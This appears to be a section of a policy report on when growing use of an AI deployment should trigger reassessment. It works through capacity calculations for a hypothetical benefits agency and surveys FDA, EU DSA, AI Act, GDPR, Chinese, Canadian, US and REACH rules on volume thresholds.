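A cap of 2,550 claims a day protects the agency's reviewers only while the figures behind it stay accurate. If claims get harder or reviewers leave, the cap should be lower. The agency therefore also needs a volume threshold, a stated level of use at which it must reassess the deployment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that assessment should continue as the system, its users and its surroundings change, because a deployment may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation. Deployers still have to choose what to measure and at what level to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one provider lists unexpected usage after deployment among its key risks but sets no threshold for acting on it.

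### What to measure

| Trigger | Example for the agency | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | 2,250 claims a day | Steady growth | Harder claims, loss of reviewers |
| Multiple of design volume | Twice the design volume (4,000 claims a day) | Growth, in deployments of any size | Harder claims, and any limit below the multiple |
| Utilisation | 0.85 | Growth, harder claims, loss of reviewers | Errors in claims the system settles alone |
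| Spare audit hours | Fewer than 10 a day | Loss of the means to find confident errors | Whether such errors are occurring |
| Referral rate | 12% of claims | A change in the kind of claim | Growth, confident errors |
| Appeals | A sharp rise in the share that succeed | Errors that people notice and contest | Errors that nobody contests |

Outsiders can verify a fixed count easily, so it suits contracts and laws. But the agency has to choose carefully the period over which it averages the count. If 6,000 claims arrive on one day and 2,000 on each of the month's other 20 working days, the daily average is about 2,190. That average wouldn't reach a threshold of 2,250, even though reviewers had twice as much work as they could do on the busiest day.

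A threshold set as a multiple of design volume lets one rule cover deployments of many sizes, but it does not reflect the volume at which a particular deployment fails. At the agency, a threshold of twice the design volume would trigger a reassessment at 4,000 claims a day, but reviewers run out of time at 3,000.

Utilisation reflects any change in the reviewers' workload, provided the agency calculates it from the 12 minutes that a proper review takes. It doesn't cover the 90% of claims that the system settles alone. The agency checks those through audits, so audit hours are worth tracking separately. The agency can calculate these as the hours left over after referrals, but managers may have spent that time on something else, such as complaints. Counting completed audits would show whether they had.

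A rise in the referral rate from 10% to 12% on a day with 2,000 claims would rarely happen by chance, so this trigger can show within days that the mix of claims has changed. It fails if the system assigns high confidence to unfamiliar claims and gets them wrong. Appeals might eventually expose those errors. The share of appeals that succeed is probably a better signal than the number of appeals, since that share doubled at YouTube when software took over from moderators.

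Because every measure has gaps, a deployer should track several and reassess when any one reaches its threshold. This causes more false alarms, which take up the time of the people who carry out reassessments.

### Where round multiples come from

Regulators and companies often set the threshold at a round multiple of the original volume. In drug manufacturing, a company tests tablets from a small pilot batch and later makes them in larger ones. FDA's *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (1995), guidance from the US drug regulator, lets a company increase the batch to up to ten times the pilot size and note the change in its annual report, if the formulation, procedures and type of equipment stay the same. For larger batches, the guidance also calls for more detailed tests of how the tablets dissolve, three months of accelerated stability testing, and a supplement to the company's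 application.

The guidance cites a workshop and university research and describes itself as the "best judgment" of the regulator's staff, but it does not derive the factor of ten. It also defines a pilot batch as at least a tenth of full production, so the factor may simply let companies move from pilot to full production under the lighter rules. NIH's *Manufacturing Scale Up Drugs and Biologics* (2024) warns that the tenfold rule does not always apply. *Best Practices for the Development, Scale-up, and Post-approval Change Control* proposes relying on a tested operating range instead. A company that stayed within its approved range would not have to notify the regulator of a larger batch, and one without enough technical evidence would follow the existing rule.

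Anthropic once used multiples of computing power to decide when to test its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (2023) called for tests of dangerous capabilities every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would take to train an equally capable model without improved training methods. The tests were meant to give warning while effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern. If a model narrowly avoided the warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level, which left room to continue training during the tests.

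This explains why the buffer had to be larger than the interval, but the policy's evaluation protocol doesn't explain the choice of six and four. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4* (2026) centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports. Neither the FDA nor Anthropic supported its multiple with a calculation from a measured limit. Round numbers are easy to remember and enforce, but the benefits agency has enough figures to calculate its own.

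### Deriving the agency's threshold

The calculation starts with the volume at which each part of the deployment reaches its limit.

| Part of the deployment | Calculation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | 3 serious errors a day ÷ 0.0005 per claim | 6,000 claims a day |
| Human review | 60 hours ÷ (10% referred × 0.2 hours each) | 3,000 claims a day |

The error limit uses 0.0005 because that is the highest rate the agency's clean test could not rule out. The review limit is lower, so it sets the threshold.

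A threshold of 3,000 would be too late, because the agency cannot add reviewers overnight. If volume grows by a fraction g each month and adding capacity takes L months, volume will have multiplied by (1 + g)^L before help arrives. The agency should therefore act at

threshold = limit ÷ (1 + g)^L

With 10% growth a month and three months to add reviewers, this is 3,000 ÷ 1.331, or about 2,250 claims a day. That is only 13% above the design volume, and the agency would reach it about five weeks after launch.

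| Monthly growth | 1 month to add capacity | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,857 | 2,592 | 2,239 |
| 10% | 2,727 | 2,254 | 1,693 |
| 20% | 2,500 | 1,736 | 1,005 |

If the threshold is below 2,000, the agency should have started hiring before launch. A popular service can grow 20% a month. *Building Software Systems at Google and Lessons Learned* (Dean, 2010) gives roughly that figure for Google's search traffic in 1999 and 2000.

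The lead time L runs from when volume crosses the threshold until the new reviewers work at full speed, so it includes the reassessment. If the agency checks its volume only once a month, it may notice the crossing up to a month late, which lowers the threshold to about 2,050. Training can also temporarily lower the limit by taking experienced staff off reviews, as it did in California.

The choice of limit matters just as much. At 3,000 claims a day the reviewers have no slack. If the agency wants to keep their utilisation at or below 0.85, the limit is 2,550 and the threshold is about 1,900, which daily volume had already passed at approval. The error limit of 6,000 is also generous, because it allows an average of three serious errors a day, so some days will have more. If the agency wants no more than three on 95% of days, and errors are independent, the error limit falls to about 2,700,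 below the 3,000 claims the reviewers can handle. Improving a system may also take longer than hiring reviewers. The agency should therefore calculate a threshold for each limit, using the lead time for that limit, and adopt the lowest.

The formula assumes smooth growth. Dean notes that Yahoo, a new partner, doubled Google's traffic overnight in July 2000. A jump like that could take the agency past its threshold and its limit on the same day. So the agency should also reassess before any planned change that would push volume over the threshold, such as taking on another region.

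Many small increases can also add up unnoticed. Five successive increases of 10% raise volume by 61%, although each is smaller than the agency's 13% margin. The agency can instead measure growth from the volume in its last full approval. Under FDA guidance, changes in a drug's composition are similarly measured from the approved composition rather than from earlier small changes.

### Carrying out the reassessment

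Crossing the threshold should start a reassessment automatically. If the team that runs the system decided when to start one, it would have a reason to delay, because its managers probably reward growth. At the agency, an official outside the project could receive the daily figures and open the reassessment. Reviewers should also be able to request one, since they may notice they are rushing before it appears in any statistic.

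*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for deciding what an organisation needs before it deploys an AI agent. Events such as a change of scale trigger a targeted reassessment, which reopens only the questions that the change affects. Earlier evidence counts only while the conditions under which it was gathered still hold, including the workload and the version of the system. The method rates each capability a deployment needs as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. *AI-GRACE* acknowledges that nobody has shown empirically that the method improves decisions, but its ratings are a convenient way to organise a reassessment. Suppose the agency wants to grow to 4,000 claims a day.

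| Assumption at approval | Evidence for 4,000 claims a day | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors average at most three a day | The clean test supports a bound of two a day, if the claims are of the same kind | Sufficient |
| Reviewers have time for every referral | They have 60 of the 80 hours needed | Partially sufficient |
| Reviewers catch nine in ten wrong suggestions | Nobody has measured this | Not yet demonstrated |
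| Staff audit claims that the system settles alone | Referrals leave no hours for audits | Absent |
| The appeals office can correct a shared error | Nobody has tried a large batch of identical appeals | Not yet demonstrated |

To fill in such a table, staff need hourly and daily counts of arriving claims, the time a full review takes, the hours of work outstanding, and the results of audits and appeals. They should also compare recent claims with those in the original test, because the rating in the first row depends on their similarity. Cuneo and colleagues point out that a record without incidents is informative only if the organisation could have detected failures. At 2,850 claims a day, the agency has time to audit only 15, so it could go for months without finding an error that occurs daily.

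The agency can measure how well reviewers work under load before volume rises. For a few days, seven of the ten reviewers could handle all 200 daily referrals, which would raise their utilisation to 0.95. The other three could independently decide 90 of the same claims each day, and the agency could compare the results. It would also have to plant invented claims with known errors, because 90 real ones contain only about one seriously wrong suggestion on average.

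Volume can keep growing in the meantime as long as it stays below the limit, but the agency should fix a stopping point in advance. If volume reaches 3,000 before anyone has made a decision, the system should take no more than that, and clerks should handle the rest. Otherwise a slow reassessment has the same effect as an approval. Stopping costs money, so someone has to budget for it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could support a pause in training.

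Cuneo and colleagues allow a protective response to narrow or suspend activity, but require a new decision to expand it. The agency could apply this rule by letting a duty manager cut the system's share of claims at once, but letting only the senior official who answers for wrong decisions raise it. That official should hear directly from the head of the review team, and the written decision should state the new design volume, the evidence for it and the next threshold.

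### Possible outcomes

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists decisions that can follow an evaluation: deploying or blocking a system, giving it more or less autonomy, sending cases to human review, and rolling back a change. Cuneo and colleagues add redesign, stronger controls and a narrower scope. These options also apply to a deployment that is growing beyond what its approval covered.

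| Outcome | When it fits | What the agency would do |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | All limits are comfortably above forecast volume | Record the new volume and threshold |
| Hold volume | Evidence is missing, or new capacity is on its way | Cap the system at 2,550 claims a day and give the rest to clerks |
| Add reviewers | Review has the lowest limit | Hire six more to handle 4,000 claims a day at a utilisation of 0.85 |
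| Narrow the use | Errors are concentrated in one kind of case | Send all claims from the self-employed to clerks |
| Change referral rules | Some referrals find almost nothing | Drop a rule after auditing the claims it flagged |
| Redesign | Errors share a cause within the system | Correct how it reads a form, then repeat the test |
| Withdraw | The method is unlawful, or no volume is acceptable | Return all claims to clerks |

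Adding reviewers helps only until the agency reaches another limit. With 20 reviewers, it could review referrals from 6,000 claims a day, which is also its error limit. To process more claims, it would need a better system or better evidence about the current one. If it ran 12,000 test claims without a serious error, its error limit would rise to 12,000 claims a day.

A reassessment that considers only capacity can miss a more basic fault, such as the unlawful income averaging behind Robodebt. A large rise in volume is a good reason to check again whether the method itself is sound, because any faults in it will affect many more people.

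### Growing in stages

When a deployer raises volume in stages, with a pause for checks at each, a wrong decision affects fewer people. Dean explains that Google's engineers did something similar for individual search requests. Some requests crashed the servers that handled them, so sending one to thousands of machines at once could have crashed them all. The software therefore tried a request on one machine first, as a "canary", and sent it to the rest only if that machine completed it. After several failures, the software rejected the request.

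A wrongly refused claim may not come to light for weeks, whereas a crash is obvious almost immediately, so the pause at each stage, or hold point, must last long enough for people to find errors. Suppose the agency extends its system to the self-employed and, unknown to the agency, the system makes a serious error in one in 200 of their claims. If it starts with 100 of these claims a day on top of its usual 2,000, total referrals take 42 of its 60 daily review hours, leaving enough time to audit the 90 new claims that the system settles alone. People then see every new claim, and after six days there is a 95% chance that at least one serious error has occurred for them to find, with three expected on average.

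If the agency instead adds 1,000 claims a day from the start, it reaches 3,000 and has no time for audits. The system makes about five serious errors a day on the new claims, and the agency has to wait for appeals to learn about them.

Each stage should use the same process as the next, unlike Robodebt's manual stage. Even then, a stage cannot show how reviewers would cope with a higher volume than it reaches, so the agency would also need the rehearsal with seven reviewers. Before each stage begins, the agency should write down which findings would stop the next one, because a team that has already announced an expansion will be tempted to explain away bad results.

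### Rechecking decisions made under overload

A reassessment may show that reviewers have been overloaded for some time. Fixing the overload helps future claimants but does not correct wrong decisions already made.

Suppose the agency handled 6,000 claims a day for 20 working days, and its reviewers spent 6 minutes on each of the 12,000 claims referred to them. If they missed 27% of wrong suggestions, as in the earlier example, about 32 of those claims would have a serious error. Rechecking all 12,000 at 12 minutes each would take 2,400 hours. If the agency has returned to its original volume and uses its 20 spare hours a day, that is 120 working days, so claimants might wait half a year for a correction.

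The agency can shorten the wait for the people likely to suffer most by starting with refusals. If these make up a quarter of the claims, checking them takes 30 working days. Within that group, reviewers could begin with the claims their colleagues decided fastest. They should also recheck a random sample of the payments to see whether rechecking the rest is worth the effort. As in an audit, they should decide each claim afresh before looking at the earlier decision.

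Some evidence exists only outside the file, so rereading the file would not uncover it. To obtain these documents, the agency could write to people whose claims it refused during the overload, explain that the review was shorter than usual, and reopen the period for appeals, though this would create extra work. None of this is possible unless the agency has recorded which decisions it made under overload and how long each review took.

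### Objections to thresholds

Volume is a crude measure of risk. A thousand poor film recommendations matter less than one wrongful eviction, and benefits may grow in proportion to harms. But crossing a threshold only starts a reassessment, which may well find that growth is good for everyone. Organisations also already count volume and can hardly dispute the count. A threshold based on review hours and error tolerance is less crude than a round multiple, because it reflects what would go wrong and when.

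Deployers can avoid thresholds by splitting a deployment. If three regional offices each run the system on 1,200 claims a day, none reaches the threshold of 2,250. Together they handle 3,600, and if they share the agency's ten reviewers, utilisation is 1.2. The remedy is to add up all uses that share a model, a review team or an appeals office. Cuneo and colleagues also note that shared dependencies, competition for capacity and correlated failures may call for an assessment across several deployments. Offices with separate reviewers have separate review limits, but a type of form that the system misreads would still affect all three at once. Adding up uses works less well when unrelated organisations buy the same product, because the vendor may be the only one who knows the total.

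Reassessments can also become a formality. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that some self-assessments there had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the value of an evaluation depends on whether it influences deployment decisions and safeguards. An organisation can check this by counting how many reassessments led to a change, although a low count is ambiguous, since a well-run deployment may need none. A stronger safeguard is to require new measurements, such as the reviewers' catch rate at the new workload, rather than accept a form confirming that human review is in place.

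The objection that thresholds neglect small systems is harder to answer. A system that advises on 20 child protection cases a day may never grow, yet one of its errors could be worse than hundreds at the benefits agency. A volume threshold can't replace an assessment based on severity before launch. It can be combined with a fixed timetable, like the three-monthly tests in Anthropic's 2023 policy, so that a system that never grows is still reassessed. Severity can also determine how much change an approval allows. FDA guidance puts certain changes in composition in its strictest category when a drug's effective dose is close to its harmful dose, while the same changes to other drugs may need fewer tests. A deployer could likewise let the benefits system grow by 13% before reassessing it, but reassess the child protection system after any growth.

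### When reassessments form a queue

Reassessments take skilled people's time, so they can pile up just as referrals do. Suppose an organisation runs 100 deployments, each growing by 10% a month, and one reassessment takes 80 hours. If each deployment needs a reassessment whenever its volume doubles, the organisation needs about 165 a year, which take 13,200 hours. If each needs one after every 13% of growth, there are about 940 a year, which take 75,000 hours. Thresholds close to current volume are safer for each deployment but can overwhelm the team responsible for all of them. Organisations can reduce the load by adding enough capacity for a year's growth at each reassessment, which moves the next threshold further away.

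Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor who receives more reports of AI risks than it can investigate. Each month it receives an average of 25 reports from the public, 12 from organised testing events and 5 from experts. It can handle half of the average workload it observes in the first three months, a utilisation of 2. The team ran 100 simulations of 15 months for each of four policies, in which the supervisor took reports in order of arrival, at random, by priority, or by priority with an adjustment to cover different kinds of risk. Priority combined the potential damage with how easily people would encounter the problem.

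In a typical run, the backlog grew steadily when the supervisor took reports in order of arrival. When it went by priority, the average potential damage of the reports it handled was three times as high, at 559 on the model's scale compared with 181. With the adjustment for coverage, the average was 458. But high-priority reports took about 30% more work each, so the same capacity would cover roughly a quarter fewer reports.

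Priority rules also shifted attention from the public to experts. Cebrian and colleagues then let people respond to how the supervisor treated them, so that groups reported less when the supervisor neglected their reports. Expert reports increased, public reports declined, and problems such as poor content moderation returned because nobody was dealing with them.

Much of this follows from two assumptions in the model, that expert reports carry greater potential damage and that the supervisor knows the damage before investigating. Cebrian and colleagues also tried the policies on real ChatGPT conversations, but they used automatic toxicity scores to stand in for damage, so this test cannot confirm how a real supervisor would fare. They describe their models as simplified. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would affect reassessments too. A reassessment team that always takes the largest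 deployments first may never reach a small one whose users have given up complaining. It could guard against this by choosing some deployments at random.

Automation is another way to deal with the queue. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of product changes, almost all of which people had conducted until then. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing risks and requirements. The team would then verify that it had met those requirements before launch. People would still review some projects, for instance those with new risks, but no longer by default.

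Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. According to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, Meta also said it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme and was refining its processes to identify risks better and "streamline decision-making". In the documents that Allyn and Bond saw, however, Meta was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Krieger accepted that automation could streamline reviews but warned that quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. He added that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive in their jobs to put privacy first. According to Allyn and Bond, Meta judges its product teams partly on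 how quickly they launch.

Meta's reply describes a reasonable division of labour. If most product changes are minor, people could spend more time on the rest. Whether this works depends on who decides which changes are minor. According to the documents, product teams would decide, and a team that does not recognise a new risk will not ask for a person to review it. Random audits could find such cases, provided the auditors judge each one independently and have the power to stop a launch. Meta's reviews cover all kinds of product changes, but an organisation that automated its volume reassessments would face the same problem, and its automated assessor would also have its own design volume.

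When there are too few reassessors, the safest default is to hold each deployment at its approved volume until someone is free to assess it. The delay then falls on the organisation that wants to grow, which can usually pay for more reassessors. This default is less attractive in a public service. If the benefits agency has no clerks to take the extra claims, holding the system's volume makes claimants wait, and the agency would have to weigh the harm from that delay against the harm from letting the system decide their claims before it is reassessed.

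## What laws and official policies require when use grows

A deployer can change or ignore a volume threshold it set itself, but not one set by law. Some laws and official policies require an organisation to act when the number of users reaches a specified level. Others apply when a system or its use changes, regardless of the number of users, and some only set a date for the next review.

### China's thresholds for AI companions

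Since 15 July 2026, companies that offer AI companions to the public in China have had to assess a service's safety when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the rule in April with four other government bodies. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must also assess a service before launch, when new technology changes it significantly, when it may threaten national security or the public interest, and whenever the CAC requires an assessment.

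The measures cover only services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction (Article 2, translated into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). They do not cover customer service, work assistants or question-answering tools, and would not cover a system that sorts benefit claims.

The assessment must cover how many users the service has, their ages, how long they use it, and how the provider handles complaints and responds to users in danger. Much of this work grows with the number of users. For example, when a provider detects a risk of suicide, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a companion service with 100,000 weekly users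 would have 150 such users, and one with 1 million would have 1,500. The true numbers could be higher or lower, because people who seek out an AI companion may differ from ChatGPT's users.

A service passes these thresholds early. If it then grows from 1 million users to 50 million, the growth alone does not trigger another assessment. Provincial offices of the CAC review the reports in writing every year, which may partly fill the gap. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. For most companies, losing access to users would matter far more. The authorities can stop a service from registering new users or order it to close, and app stores must check that a provider has completed its assessment before they list the app.

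### The EU's threshold of 45 million users

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) justifies the threshold on the grounds that a failure in a service of this size can affect many people in several countries and may be especially hard to identify and correct. The Commission must adjust the figure if the EU's population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level. Unlike the tenfold rule for drug batches, the threshold has a stated rationale, but it does not mark a measured point of failure.

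Providers publish their user numbers at least every six months, and once a service reaches 45 million users, the Commission decides whether to designate it. The duties apply only after designation, and the provider has four months from notification to comply. By then it must have assessed the systemic risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before it introduces functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine a provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

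Under Article 33, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, the Commission also ends a service's designation if its number of users stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The pornographic site Stripchat lost its designation in May 2025, according to the European Commission's list of designated services, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. The one-year condition stops a service with about 45 million users from moving in and out of the stricter rules every few months.

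### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot it had designated (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The user numbers count people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. The first two come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. OpenAI published the third on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The fourth comes from Search Engine Journal and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

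| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

The Commission designated ChatGPT just over ten months after OpenAI published its figure of 120.4 million users. It designated the shopping site Shein only two months after Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that the legal question for ChatGPT was whether a service that composes an answer, instead of returning a list of links, is an "online search engine". The size of ChatGPT's user base was not in dispute. In April 2026 a Commission spokesman still said that language models needed analysis on a "case-by-case basis",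 according to The News' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*.

According to the press release *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission eventually decided that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine, and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they had explored ways to designate the chatbot in a paper three years earlier.

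If the six-month average grew smoothly, it passed 45 million in April 2025. On that estimate, OpenAI's extra duties begin about 20 months after ChatGPT search reached the size at which EU lawmakers wanted closer supervision. The act's general duties for search engines already applied in the meantime. A numerical threshold specifies only how large a service must be, and officials may need longer to decide whether the service belongs to the category the law covers. Lawmakers who want duties in force at 45 million users would have to start the process well below that number, just as the benefits agency has to start hiring before its reviewers run out of time.

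User numbers are also an imperfect measure of volume. Someone who asks one question a month counts the same as someone who asks a hundred a day, so a service could handle several times as many requests without gaining any users.

### Is growth a modification under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets a user threshold, but only for general-purpose models. The Commission may consider a model's reach when deciding whether to classify it as a systemic risk, and the act presumes that this reach has a high impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The act sets no such threshold for AI systems that help make decisions about people's lives, but it classes many of them as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. If the invented agency were in the EU, several provisions would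 be relevant to its growth.

| Provision | Operative words | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 3 and 43, substantial modification | A change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" | Providers, meaning developers or those who sell a system under their own name |
| Article 14, human oversight by design | "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use" | Providers |
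| Article 26, human oversight in practice | People with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" | Deployers |
| Article 27, rights impact assessment | "the period of time within which, and the frequency with which" the deployer intends to use the system | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that assess credit or price life and health insurance |

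These duties were due to start in August 2026 for benefits systems and the other uses listed in the act. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 27 covers only the listed uses, so the earlier date applies to it. Under Article 111, a private company's system that is already in service when the duties start will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, so the company could greatly expand its use without bringing it under the act. The 2024 text gives systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

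A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market or into service. It needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance with the act's technical requirements or "results in a modification to the intended purpose". A deployer that makes such a modification takes on the provider's legal duties.

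Higher volume alone probably does not qualify. The definition refers to a change "to an AI system", and the agency's software is the same at 3,000 claims a day as at 2,000. The examples in the act's preamble, a new operating system or a new software architecture, also concern the technology. But the act defines a system's intended purpose to include the "specific context and conditions of use" that its provider has specified. If the vendor's instructions required one reviewer for every 200 claims, an agency with ten reviewers and 3,000 claims would be using the system under conditions the vendor had not assessed. It would more clearly be breaching Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the instructions. Both arguments depend on the vendor having written down a limit.

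The agency's response to higher volume is more likely to count as a modification. Suppose that, at 6,000 claims a day, it halves the referral rate to reduce its reviewers' workload. This changes how the system operates and removes part of the human check that the original assessment relied on. There is a good case that this is a substantial modification if the vendor never planned for the lower rate, but it is not one if the vendor made the rate adjustable and assessed the whole range. The duties are not yet in force, so these readings are untested.

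Articles 14 and 26 apply throughout a system's use, so growth could in principle put an organisation in breach of them. "Necessary support" can reasonably include enough colleagues and enough time per case, but the act gives no number for either. It also divides responsibility awkwardly. The provider must design a system that people can oversee effectively without knowing how many people each customer will employ, while the deployer chooses the staff but may know little about how long a proper check takes.

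### Keeping the rights assessment up to date

Article 27 deals most directly with volume. Before first using a high-risk system, the agency would have to describe how often it intends to use it, whom it may affect, what harm it may cause and how human oversight will work. If the agency later considers that any of these elements "has changed or is no longer up to date", it must take "the necessary steps to update the information". A rise from 2,000 to 3,000 claims a day changes the frequency of use, and a cut in review time from 12 minutes to 6 arguably changes the oversight, even if volume stays flat.

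The duty is weaker than a volume threshold in two ways. The deployer judges whether something has changed enough to matter, and the act does not specify a percentage. The deployer also only has to update the information, so it could replace one figure with another without checking whether its reviewers can cope. But a public body that had recorded 2,000 claims a day, and was handling 6,000 when something went wrong, would find it hard to explain why it had not updated the figure.

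### When overload changes the legal status of a decision

EU data protection law already applies to systems like the agency's. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk. Article 35(11) requires it to review, where necessary, whether its processing still follows that assessment, "at least when there is a change of the risk represented by processing operations". This depends on a change in risk rather than volume, but the two overlap because European data protection authorities treat the number of people affected as one sign of large-scale processing, which in turn suggests high risk. As with Article 27, the organisation is the first to judge whether a review is necessary.

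Article 22 of the GDPR also bears on review capacity. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Organisations may make them only in limited circumstances, for instance where a law authorises them and protects the people concerned. According to guidelines that the authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement exempts a decision from these limits only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result.

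An agency could therefore start making what are legally automated decisions without changing its software or written procedure. At 200 referrals a day, its reviewers might weigh the evidence and make the referred decisions themselves. If referrals tripled and reviewers began approving suggestions unread, their review would be nominal and the decisions would legally be automated. The GDPR doesn't set a minimum time for a meaningful review, so a regulator or court would have to decide from the facts whether the reviews were meaningful, probably after a complaint.

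### Reviews by the calendar

Government policies on the public sector's own use of AI rely more on scheduled reviews. Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* calls for a review after a material change and every 12 months. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to update their impact assessments on a schedule, and also when a system's functionality or scope changes. For decisions in the two highest of its four impact levels, a person must make the final decision, so the human work grows with the number of cases. On the Canadian assessment form, departments give their reasons for automating, and one of the listed options is an existing backlog of cases. A department that chooses this option already knows it has more work than its staff can handle, so this would be a good time to ask who will review the system's output.

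In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) contains the current instructions to federal agencies on AI. An agency that uses AI for high-impact purposes, such as deciding who gets a government service, must assess the likely effects beforehand, set its own schedule for reassessing them, monitor the system and provide suitable human oversight. The memorandum's stricter 2024 predecessor, M-24-10, required a human review at least once a year and after significant modifications to the AI or to "the conditions or context" of its use.

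"Material change", "scope" and "context" could each be read to include a large rise in volume, but they don't have to be. An agency may sincerely believe that handling more of the same claims doesn't change the scope. In that case, only the scheduled annual review would prompt a reassessment. The table shows what the benefits agency would find at its first annual review if it started at 2,000 claims a day and hired no one.

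| Monthly growth | Claims a day at the review | Utilisation | Months already spent above capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,536 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 5% | 3,592 | 1.20 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 6,277 | 2.09 | 7.7 |
| 20% | 17,832 | 5.94 | 9.8 |

An annual review is frequent enough for a service that grows by up to about 3.4% a month. At that rate, its reviewers run out of time just as the review takes place. Many public services grow more slowly, and for them a fixed date is simple and hard to avoid. An annual review also catches changes that a volume count misses, such as a gradual shift in the kind of claim. For a fast-growing service, the review mostly records an overload that began months earlier.

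### NIST on scaling human monitoring

US officials know that human checks are hard to scale. In March 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). The report describes problems but sets no requirements. It lists "scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts" among the barriers, because adding users or locations can make it hard to keep people involved in checking.

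The evidence for this barrier is thin. The project as a whole drew on 87 papers and on three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and passages from the papers into themes. But the passage on scaling is based on one participant's question about how human labelling should interact with using a model as a judge, and on one paper by Roman Yampolskiy, who warns that humans "may not be able to keep up with the speed and complexity". Neither source measures the problem, so the report shows only that informed people worry about it. The code review figures from He and colleagues are better evidence that it occurs.

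Participants also mentioned the cost of keeping a person involved and the difficulty of hiring qualified staff. Some wanted "deviation thresholds", which would trigger a review or a correction when a system departed too far from its normal performance. Rao and colleagues treat how to set these thresholds as a gap, and how often to monitor as an open question. An agency that turned to NIST for a volume at which to reassess its system would therefore not find one.

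### Chemicals by the tonne

Laws outside AI have dealt with growing volume for longer. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law (2006), a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must generally register it and supply safety data. The standard requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. From 10 tonnes, they include a 28-day toxicity study in animals and a report on how people can use the substance safely. From 100 tonnes, they also include a 90-day study. When a company reaches the next threshold for a registered substance, Article 12 requires it to tell the European Chemicals Agency immediately what additional information the company needs to meet the new requirements.

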